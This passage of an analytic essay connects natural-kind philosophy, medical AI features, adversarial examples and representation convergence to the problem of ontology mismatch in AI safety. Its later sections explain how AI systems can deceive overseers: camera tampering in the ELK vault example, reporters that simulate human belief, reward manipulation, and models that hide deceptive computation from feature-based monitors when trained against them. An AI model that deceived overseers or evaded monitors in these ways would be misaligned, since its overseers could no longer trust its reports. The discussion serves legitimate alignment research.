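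The psychologist Peter Zachar calls psychiatric diagnoses practical kinds and judges them by how well they serve purposes such as choosing a treatment or predicting the course of an illness. Different purposes may need different categories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses psychiatric categories to illustrate a related position, promiscuous realism, which accepts many overlapping classifications as equally legitimate. Zachar's approach has more in common with Boyd's than it may seem. In 2011, Zachar, the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and the philosopher Carl Craver argued that the best model for psychiatric disorders is clusters held together by mechanisms, much as Boyd described them.

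Whether retinal sex counts as a real category depends on the account. Sex fits Boyd's account well, because chromosomes and hormones make many differences between male and female bodies occur together. The extra vessel branches in men's retinas may be one of these differences, though nobody has traced how hormones would produce the branches. Strictly, however, the network's category is "retinas that score above the cut-off", which doesn't match sex exactly. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.97 means the cut-off misclassifies about one person in eleven. On the practical view, the category has almost no value because doctors already know their patients' sex.

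The depression biotypes currently fail Boyd's test. His account allows vague borders but requires the properties to cluster, and the number of biotypes changes from study to study. On the practical view, the question is still open. If a trial showed that patients do better when doctors choose treatments by biotype, the biotypes would be good categories even if nobody knew the mechanism, at least until continuous scores guided treatment better.

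Goodman's riddle also applies to the practical view. The claim that a category helps doctors choose a treatment is about future patients, but a successful trial covers only past ones. Knowing the mechanism gives a reason to expect the category to keep helping, and some idea of what would make it stop.

### Accurate classifiers trained on patterns people cannot see

Neither account requires people to perceive what defines a category. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks rely on real patterns that people cannot see. They began with adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for people to notice but that make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers had attributed such mistakes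 to noise that the network had picked up in training.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y·f(x)* is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Suppose the average is 0.5. If an invisible change can shift the feature by 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.4, and the feature is robust. If it can shift the feature by 0.8, the worst-case average is −0.3, so the feature is useful but non-robust, since the change makes it point to the wrong class.

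Ordinary training takes no account of this difference, because both features lower the loss. To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images, the team proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a standard network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They assigned each training photograph a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every cat as a dog.
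3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the network classified the photograph as the new class. To a person, it still showed a cat.
4. They saved the altered photograph with its new label.
5. They trained a fresh network on these photographs alone, nearly all of which looked mislabelled.
6. They tested the fresh network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The table shows the share of test photographs that the fresh networks classified correctly. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs.

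| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the labels on those training photographs were consistently wrong for what the photographs visibly showed. A network that had learned what cats look like would have called every cat in the test a dog. The fresh networks must have learned largely from the invisible changes, and what they learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

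Other researchers repeated the experiment and questioned the interpretation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether faint traces of robust features had leaked into the altered photographs. A simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label version, which showed that some had leaked. On the fixed-rule version it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain that result.

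*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the invisible changes were not necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it had classified wrongly, and used its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. Wallace argues that a trained network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned, and that the new network recovers some of it. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since the information can help on ordinary photographs only if the first network had learned patterns that are really there. Their reply seems right, but Wallace's result does mean that the second network did not discover those patterns independently.

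Some adversarial examples exploit only faults in one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These changes fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. A network trained on images altered this way scored only 2.5% on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes treating them separately.

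The useful patterns also may not carry over widely. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they lose most of their value when models are trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, while ordinary features keep theirs. The patterns therefore support one kind of inference and few others, which makes them poor categories by the standard of "water" and "dog". But they may not be wholly alien. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

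### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner objects that this debate has considered only two possibilities, real patterns and noise. A predictive pattern can also be an artefact, a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who thinks the horn itself changed pitch is wrong, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

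In Buckner's medical example, a computer approximates a heart trace by adding up smooth waves, but the sum overshoots wherever the trace jumps suddenly. For a clean jump, the overshoot is about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves narrows it without removing it. Because the overshoot marks the moment of the jump, it could help software time the heartbeat, but engineers who used the curve's peak to set a pacemaker's voltage would set it wrong. Whether the overshoot is an error therefore depends on the purpose, which fits the practical view of disease categories. I87, the unexplained feature in abdominal CT scans, might be a similar case. If it reflects how fast dye reaches the veins, it is misleading about the liver but still provides information about the circulation.

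Research since 2020 has made it more plausible that networks produce artefacts of their own. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples at least partly to the way networks pack more features into a representation than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so changing one feature slightly changes the reading of another. If an attacker nudges 100 unrelated features by 0.05 each, and each has an overlap of 0.2 with a target feature, the target's reading rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1. The nudges look like noise because the features are related only by their place in the representation.

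This is compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data with known non-robust features to train networks to resist attack. The networks dropped exactly those features, so they had fewer features to represent. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that researchers now expect several causes.

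A pattern that people cannot see may still be real. Buckner points out that many animals have four types of colour receptor, where most people have three, and may see real, vivid contrasts in feathers that look plain to us. To tell real patterns from artefacts, Buckner proposes that researchers find out which designs and settings produce which features. Researchers did this for a checkerboard pattern in generated images, which they traced to one setting and then largely removed. Buckner also proposes looking for the same feature with very different methods.

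Another test is whether changing the feature changes anything else. Buckner used to get migraine auras, jagged shapes in the field of vision, when cycling through one sunlit forest in Germany. During that time the auras perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but stopping them with a pill would not have changed the forest. Changing an ECG until a network's output changes, as Obermeyer's team did, tests only the network. To test the heart, researchers would need a treatment that reduces scarring, so they could check whether the slurred wave and sudden deaths both become rarer. Buckner concedes that such a test may be too strict for some sciences.

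Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, accepts much of this but thinks Buckner is too optimistic. Researchers often liken networks that use shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network has found a reliable pattern that no person has the concept to understand. The network would then predict things that scientists could not explain.

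Boge's best example is a network that learned to predict a pendulum's swing. Two numbers in its representation matched the strength of the spring and the damping in the physicists' equation. The researchers could see this because they already knew which quantities to compare the numbers with. They would have nothing to compare with a feature that no theory describes. This account fits I87, but the slurred wave is a counterexample, since people could describe and measure it once a generator had drawn it.

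### The claim that good learners converge

If very different learners arrived at the same categories, that would suggest that the categories come from the world and not from the learner. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same concepts. His *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the observation that only a little information about any part of the world matters far away from it. The heart has billions of cells, but someone feeling the pulse at the wrist can detect only a few facts about it, such as how fast and how regularly it beats. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are compact summaries of this kind, which other minds would learn too. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the natural summaries in any environment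 so that researchers could compare them with human concepts.

A commenter on that post objected that languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, although all people have similar brains. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asked Wentworth whether the summaries depend on the observer's goals. Medicine partly supports both objections, since the ICD divides heart attacks differently now that doctors choose treatments differently.

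One mathematical version of the idea has a further difficulty. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, calls this version the redundant information hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, natural abstractions are facts that many separate parts of a system each reveal. The hospital where an X-ray was taken is such a fact, because most of the small regions in the pneumonia images were each enough to identify it. A tool for detecting natural abstractions might therefore pick out the hospital before the pneumonia.

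Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using evidence from existing models, that vision and language models measure the distance between examples more alike as they get larger, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One way to measure this uses photographs with captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten closest photographs in a vision model's representation and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's. If three of those captions belong to three of those photographs, the overlap is 0.3. The result is interesting because one model was trained only on images and the other only on text.

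Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the trend toward greater similarity between larger models' representations comes from how researchers measure it. Larger models score higher even when their representations are unrelated. For example, researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger's team shuffled the examples to measure the scores that arise by chance and corrected for them. The trend then largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole layout of two representations, but it remained for measures of the overlap between nearest neighbours.

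*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) replies that the correction can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, so convergence of the whole layout is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale, because one compares which examples are neighbours and the other compares distances. The agreement that has held in every test so far is therefore fairly weak. Models are increasingly similar in which things they represent as most alike, but their boundaries between categories can still differ.

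Other papers question where the agreement comes from. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of the overall layout of their representations. Some of the similarity must come from the models' shared design and not from what they learned about the world. Gröger's results are a reason to be cautious about the exact numbers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that models converge but finds no consensus on what they converge to.

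### When models agree because they share data

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network's feature responds to pneumonia and to portable X-ray machines, it may represent pneumonia, the machine, or "pneumonia or a portable machine". Measures of similarity between models cannot show which, because a second model whose feature responds to both will match the first perfectly.

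Ilyas and colleagues found direct evidence that networks of different designs can converge on the same fragile patterns if their training data contain them. They trained five network designs on their altered photographs, and the designs that learned most from the invisible patterns were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for a different network. Convergence alone does not guarantee that people would recognise the shared categories or that the categories will last.

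Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that a category is biological when they would be unlikely to agree on a shortcut. Suppose a signal found by one model is equally likely to be biological or a quirk of one hospital group's scanners, and a second model has an 80% chance of finding the signal if it is present in its training images. If the second model trains on images from the same hospitals, it has an 80% chance of finding the signal in either case, so agreement leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If it trains on images from elsewhere, where it has only an 8% chance of finding the same quirk, agreement raises the odds that the signal is biological to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

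The calculation also applies to agreement between foundation models, which developers may train on many of the same public collections. Five such models that encode the same unnamed feature may provide little more evidence than one. Buckner notes that researchers who do not know what produces a feature also do not know what to vary. In medicine they can at least vary the hospital, the kind of instrument and the label. The evidence for the retinal sex signal is fairly varied, because researchers measured differences in vessels and colour without using a network. The evidence for the race signal in chest X-rays is less varied, because all three collections come from American hospitals and the same kind of instrument.

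## What the cases show about ontology mismatch

In AI research, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a model of the world contains. AI safety researchers were discussing mismatched ontologies years before the retinal and ECG networks provided examples. They began with the problem of giving a machine a goal, because people have to state the goal using some ontology.

### Goals written for an outdated model of the world

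When a machine replaces its model of the world with a better one, its goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" for this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose a machine has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not contain atoms.

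Medicine has a mild version of this problem whenever WHO revises the ICD. ICD-11 has no exact equivalent of ICD-10's subdivisions of heart attacks, so if a hospital rule refers to one of them, someone has to decide which patients the rule now covers.

De Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal automatically from an old model to a new one. The goal gives each state of the old model a score. Each state of the new model corresponds to old states with certain probabilities, and its score is the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities. In the test case, a machine's old model is a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Its new model has five locations. A program searched for the translation that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. It matched the ends with the ends, and split the new middle location almost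 evenly between the two old inner ones.

This translation preserves the goal of standing at the right-hand end, but it would turn a yes-or-no goal of standing in the second location from the left into a matter of degree. The second of the five locations would score 1, and the middle one would score about 0.5. The method also needs both models written out as explicit tables, which nobody has for a large neural network, and de Blanc described it as ad hoc.

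A goal that referred only to the machine's own inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the crisis, because the inputs stay the same whatever model the machine uses. De Blanc rejected this solution because people want the machine to change the outside world, and a machine that pursues a signal may learn to manipulate it.

### Asking a model what it knows

Ten years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the same concern into a problem about training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and described the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

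"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault with cameras, sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. If a sequence tampers with the camera, the video can look perfect while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere, so it has information about the theft that the people watching lack.

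Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train it on easy cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the model's representation that corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into human terms.
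- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

Suppose a model's representation of a chest scan encodes a tumour too faint for radiologists to see, and developers train a reporter on 1,000 other scans about which radiologists are certain and right. A translator, which reports what the representation encodes, and a simulator, which reports what radiologists would conclude, both answer correctly on all 1,000 scans. They have the same loss, so training cannot distinguish them. When asked about the faint tumour, the translator answers yes, while the simulator answers no because radiologists cannot see it.

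If the training data contains radiologists' mistakes, the problem is worse, because the simulator reproduces them and so has the lower loss. Pierson's team avoided this kind of problem with knee X-rays by training on patients' reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a person's whole way of interpreting a scene, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the model's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary gets longer as the two ontologies differ more. The rule for counting the people in a room is short if the model represents rigid bodies, longer if it represents molecules, and longer again if it represents atoms or fields. With enough ontology mismatch, the simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and the penalty then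 favours it.

Another idea is to compare answers across similar cases. If tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in a nearly identical one, a simulator will report it only for the first, and people might notice the inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues point out that a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

They worry more about messy mismatches than about ones like the change from classical to quantum physics, which they don't expect to be typical. In a messy mismatch, a model does part of its work in ways that have no short explanation and that people might not recognise as concepts.

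*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this argument precise with a theorem about training in which an evaluator rewards the answers it thinks are correct. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable model will end up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The second result means that honesty is not guaranteed, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely. The theorem applies only to training that treats equally capable models alike, regardless of how they work internally, so it does not cover methods that examine the representation, as the dissection of medical models does.

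Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that people and the model use the same variables. They say that without this assumption, it is hard even to define an honest answer to a question about something the model has no variable for. The difficulty is reversed for I87, the unexplained pattern in abdominal CT scans, because the model has the variable but people have no question that refers to it.

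### Two overlapping sets of concepts

Two overlapping circles can represent the mismatch, one for the concepts people have (H) and one for those a machine has (M). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, write M∩H for the overlap and M−H for what only the machine has. For the retinal network, sex belongs to the overlap. The extra vessel branches in men's retinas, if networks do use them, belonged to M−H until researchers measured them, and I87 may still belong to M−H.

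Dividing concepts into shared and unshared is too simple. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect careful inspection to reveal differences even in concepts that seem shared. The retinal network fits that expectation, since the category it uses does not match sex exactly.

Chess provides the clearest evidence of how much human and machine concepts overlap. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. This supports the view that some concepts come from the task rather than the learner.

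A study of another chess network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level, found contrary evidence. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65% from its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. But those layers have to produce a move, and the network may discard information about the centre once it has used it, without replacing it with anything alien.

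### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues went looking for M−H directly. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in AlphaZero's representation, and found candidates as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late.
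2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered and rejected.
3. They looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. In symbols, *v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻*, where *z⁺* and *z⁻* are the representations of the two lines. Many directions meet this condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero.
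4. They tested whether the concept could be taught to a machine. An early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in such positions studied some examples and then tried new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They checked for novelty by asking whether *v* was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

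Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The team also looked for more general evidence that M−H exists by counting the independent directions that AlphaZero's games and human games each occupied in AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions and human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. By this rough measure, most of what the program represents also occurs in human play.

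Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each received three or four concepts that the others did not. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
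| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than chance alone usually produces, but the evidence for it would be weaker than published.

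It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but there are few world champions to recruit. The team did run such a comparison with the machine students. Those that studied a concept's examples improved more than those given random positions, both on that concept and on random positions, so part of the benefit was general.

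In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoked a pawn into advancing, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but its use here surprised the experts. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what this puzzle shares with others for the same concept. The player who studied the concept nevertheless went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If that improvement is real, people can partly learn a machine's concept before anyone can describe it.

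### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should name such concepts with new words instead of borrowing old ones. If researchers find a neuron that responds to positive reviews and call it a "sentiment neuron", readers will assume it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new label reminds them that the two may differ. A short word is also easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat".

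The researchers tried the idea on Gemma, a Google language model. They added a word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents that word. The training data paired preferred responses with rejected ones.

Two of the new words conveyed human concepts to Gemma. One meant keeping to a requested length, and Gemma did so much more often with the word than without it. The other meant variety. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, ordinary Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly picked number. Ten uniformly random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

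Only one word went in the direction that matters for M−H, and it stood for whatever Gemma rates as a good response. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to responses requested as "extremely good" in this sense, and 3.2 to responses requested as the opposite. The responses suggested that Gemma rates effusive, richly worded answers highly and refusals poorly. This is a useful finding, but it can be stated in ordinary English.

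Hewitt and colleagues discuss this objection and three others. They accept that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to use. The medical cases suggest that naming a category is easier than identifying and measuring it. Cardiologists can describe the slurred wave in lead aVL in a sentence, but they needed a way to measure it before they could use it. "IgG4-related disease" is a helpful name, but it came after researchers had found the antibody and the cells that carry it.

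A more optimistic objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, much as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Hewitt and colleagues answer that a superhuman system will, by definition, do things people do not yet know how to do. The remaining critics want a complete, detailed map of a network's mechanisms instead of new words. The reply is that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still do not understand the worm.

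Hewitt and colleagues concede that being able to refer to a concept with a new word is different from understanding it. The label I87 already works as a new word. Researchers can refer to the feature, measure it in new patients and list the diseases it predicts, but they don't know what it is. Hewitt and colleagues' method also ties each word to the model that learned it, so a word trained for Gemma wouldn't work in another model.

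### How much predictive power survives naming

The ECG and retinal studies can be used to estimate roughly how much of a network's ability people can put into words. One way is to divide the amount by which the named features' AUC exceeds 0.5 by the same amount for the network. For sudden cardiac death, the slurred wave has an AUC of about 0.58 and the network 0.84, so the ratio is (0.58 − 0.5) / (0.84 − 0.5), or about a quarter. For sex, measurements that researchers designed by hand from retinal photographs reached 0.78 and the Google network 0.97, a ratio of about 60%.

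These percentages depend heavily on the scale. The bell-curve formula used earlier for the retinal risk scores converts each AUC into a distance between the two groups' average scores, and percentages calculated from these distances are smaller. The squares of the distances add up when independent features are combined, and percentages calculated from the squares are smaller still.

| | Sudden death from ECGs | Sex from retinal photographs |
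|---|---|---|
| AUC of the named features | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| AUC of the network | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Named share of the AUC above 0.5 | 24% | 60% |
| Named share of the distance between groups | 20% | 41% |
| Named share of the squared distance | 4% | 17% |

The last row implies that removing the slurred wave would lower the AUC only from 0.84 to about 0.835, if the wave were independent of everything else the network uses. Removing all the hand-built retinal measurements would lower an AUC of 0.97 to about 0.96.

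The two columns also measure different things. The ECG figure covers a single new feature and excludes the signs of heart disease that cardiologists already knew. The network presumably uses some of those signs, so the figure understates what people can name. The retinal figure covers everything one team thought of measuring, whether or not the Google network relies on it. That team studied young adults, while the network's score comes from older British volunteers. In both cases, the measurements may also only roughly capture what the networks detect.

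There may also be more features that haven't been named yet. One referee of *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* noted that a generator may produce different features depending on the ECG it starts from.

A fairer comparison would use the same patients to fit a model with every measurement researchers can name, then add the network's score and see how much the prediction improves. The knee study came closest, since the signs that radiologists routinely record accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score. But that figure doesn't measure how much of the score's accuracy those signs explain, and the remaining 27% could contain much of what made the network better than the radiologists' grade at predicting pain.

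### Two readings of the evidence

A hopeful reading of these cases is that people can overcome ontology mismatches with work. Eye doctors and novices both learned to tell men's retinas from women's better than chance, and Goodfire rebuilt the signal behind an Alzheimer's classifier without the original model. World champions got better at solving puzzles based on concepts that nobody had been able to name.

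A feature can also go unnamed because the records are poor, rather than because the concept is unfamiliar to clinicians. According to Holland and colleagues, nearly half of the CT features linked to later disease were not consistently documented in the radiology reports. A language model working from those reports therefore could not name feature I76, which radiologists recognised on the scans as swollen bowel.

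On the pessimistic reading, successes like these are exceptions, and most of what models learn remains unnamed. Researchers publish the features they manage to explain. Schut and colleagues discarded more than 98% of their candidate concepts before teaching began, and their pupils, four of the best chess players in the world, still missed more than half of the final puzzles. A network could still predict sudden death from an ECG lead in which the slurring had no predictive value, and the race signal in chest X-rays remains largely unexplained.

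Both readings can be right, because one concerns individual features and the other concerns whole networks. Individual features often turn out to be understandable once someone studies them. A whole network's accuracy, however, seems to come from many features, and naming a few of them explains little of it. The evidence so far supports the pessimistic reading for whole networks, but it comes from very few cases, and in most of them the researchers stopped after finding one or two features. A determined attempt to name every feature that a single medical network uses might lead to a different conclusion.

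### Overseeing a model through labelled features

Some developers hope to supervise AI models by monitoring labelled features inside them, for example by raising an alarm when a feature labelled "deception" becomes active. If further study can resolve the mismatches between a model's categories and human ones, developers can work through the unlabelled features, starting with those that most affect the model's output, and refuse to use the model for dangerous tasks until few remain.

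If a large remainder is normal, a monitor of this kind can give false reassurance. Suppose a hospital learns that the slurred wave is an artefact of its recording equipment and blocks the network from using it. By the estimate above, the network would rank patients almost exactly as well as before, and whatever else it relies on would remain unexamined. Restricting a model to named features would also make it less accurate. A sex classifier with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.97 would be wrong for about three people in ten instead of one in eleven.

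Overseers can still monitor the part of a model's decision that nobody understands. The software could calculate how much of each decision the labelled features account for, and refer the case to a person when that share is small. Overseers can also test a model's behaviour without naming the features it uses. For example, the placebo outcome in the sudden-death study was a useful check that did not require knowing about the slurred wave.

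An overseer could use a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences instead of labelling features one by one. In Christiano's terms, the tool would be a reporter. It could be a translator, which describes what the activity represents, or a simulator, which describes only what a reader would find plausible. The automatic names for CT features had the same weakness, because a plausible but wrong name could pass the test. Because a translation uses existing words, it will also tend to force a concept from M−H into the nearest human one, as Hewitt and colleagues fear.

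### Where the medical analogy breaks

Medical researchers can check a category against events that happen whether or not anyone believes in the category. They can compare the ECG network's predictions with death certificates, and a biopsy could show whether the slurred wave comes from scarring. Death certificates are imperfect because doctors sometimes misjudge the cause of death, but these errors do not depend on what the network represents.

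Researchers have no record of this kind for checking a model's honesty. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable. Suppose a model puts the probability of a tumour at 70% and answers that there is one, but the biopsy finds nothing. The answer was false but still honest. If the model had answered that there was no tumour, it would have been dishonest, even though the biopsy proved it right. The biopsy shows only whether the answer was true. To judge honesty, researchers need the 70%, which they would have to read from inside the model using the same methods they want to check.

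Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. People could then check such a model's honesty by checking whether its answers are true, but only for questions whose answers they can verify.

Harm is an intermediate case because people can count injuries much as they count deaths, but have to judge whether advice was manipulative. Labels for manipulation therefore have to come from raters, and a model will learn the raters' blind spots along with their insights. Pierson's team could bypass the radiologists by asking patients about their pain. Asking people whether they were manipulated would not provide the same correction, since those who were skilfully manipulated may not know it.

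The other difference is that a diagnostic network's training rewarded only accurate predictions, so it gave no advantage to features that cardiologists would misunderstand. Training a model against a monitor can give such features an advantage. If developers penalise the model whenever its "deception" feature is active, training can reduce the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by moving the same computation into features without labels. The networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays similarly switched to other cues when researchers blocked one, which required no intention.

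The AI in the vault searches for actions that make the predicted video look good, and tampering is one way to do that, so it also needs no intention to deceive. Doctors would create a similar problem if they chose drugs by how much each one lowered the ECG network's risk score, since a drug might smooth the trace without helping the heart. The early mepolizumab trials revealed a similar gap between patients' biological markers and how they fared because the investigators measured both.
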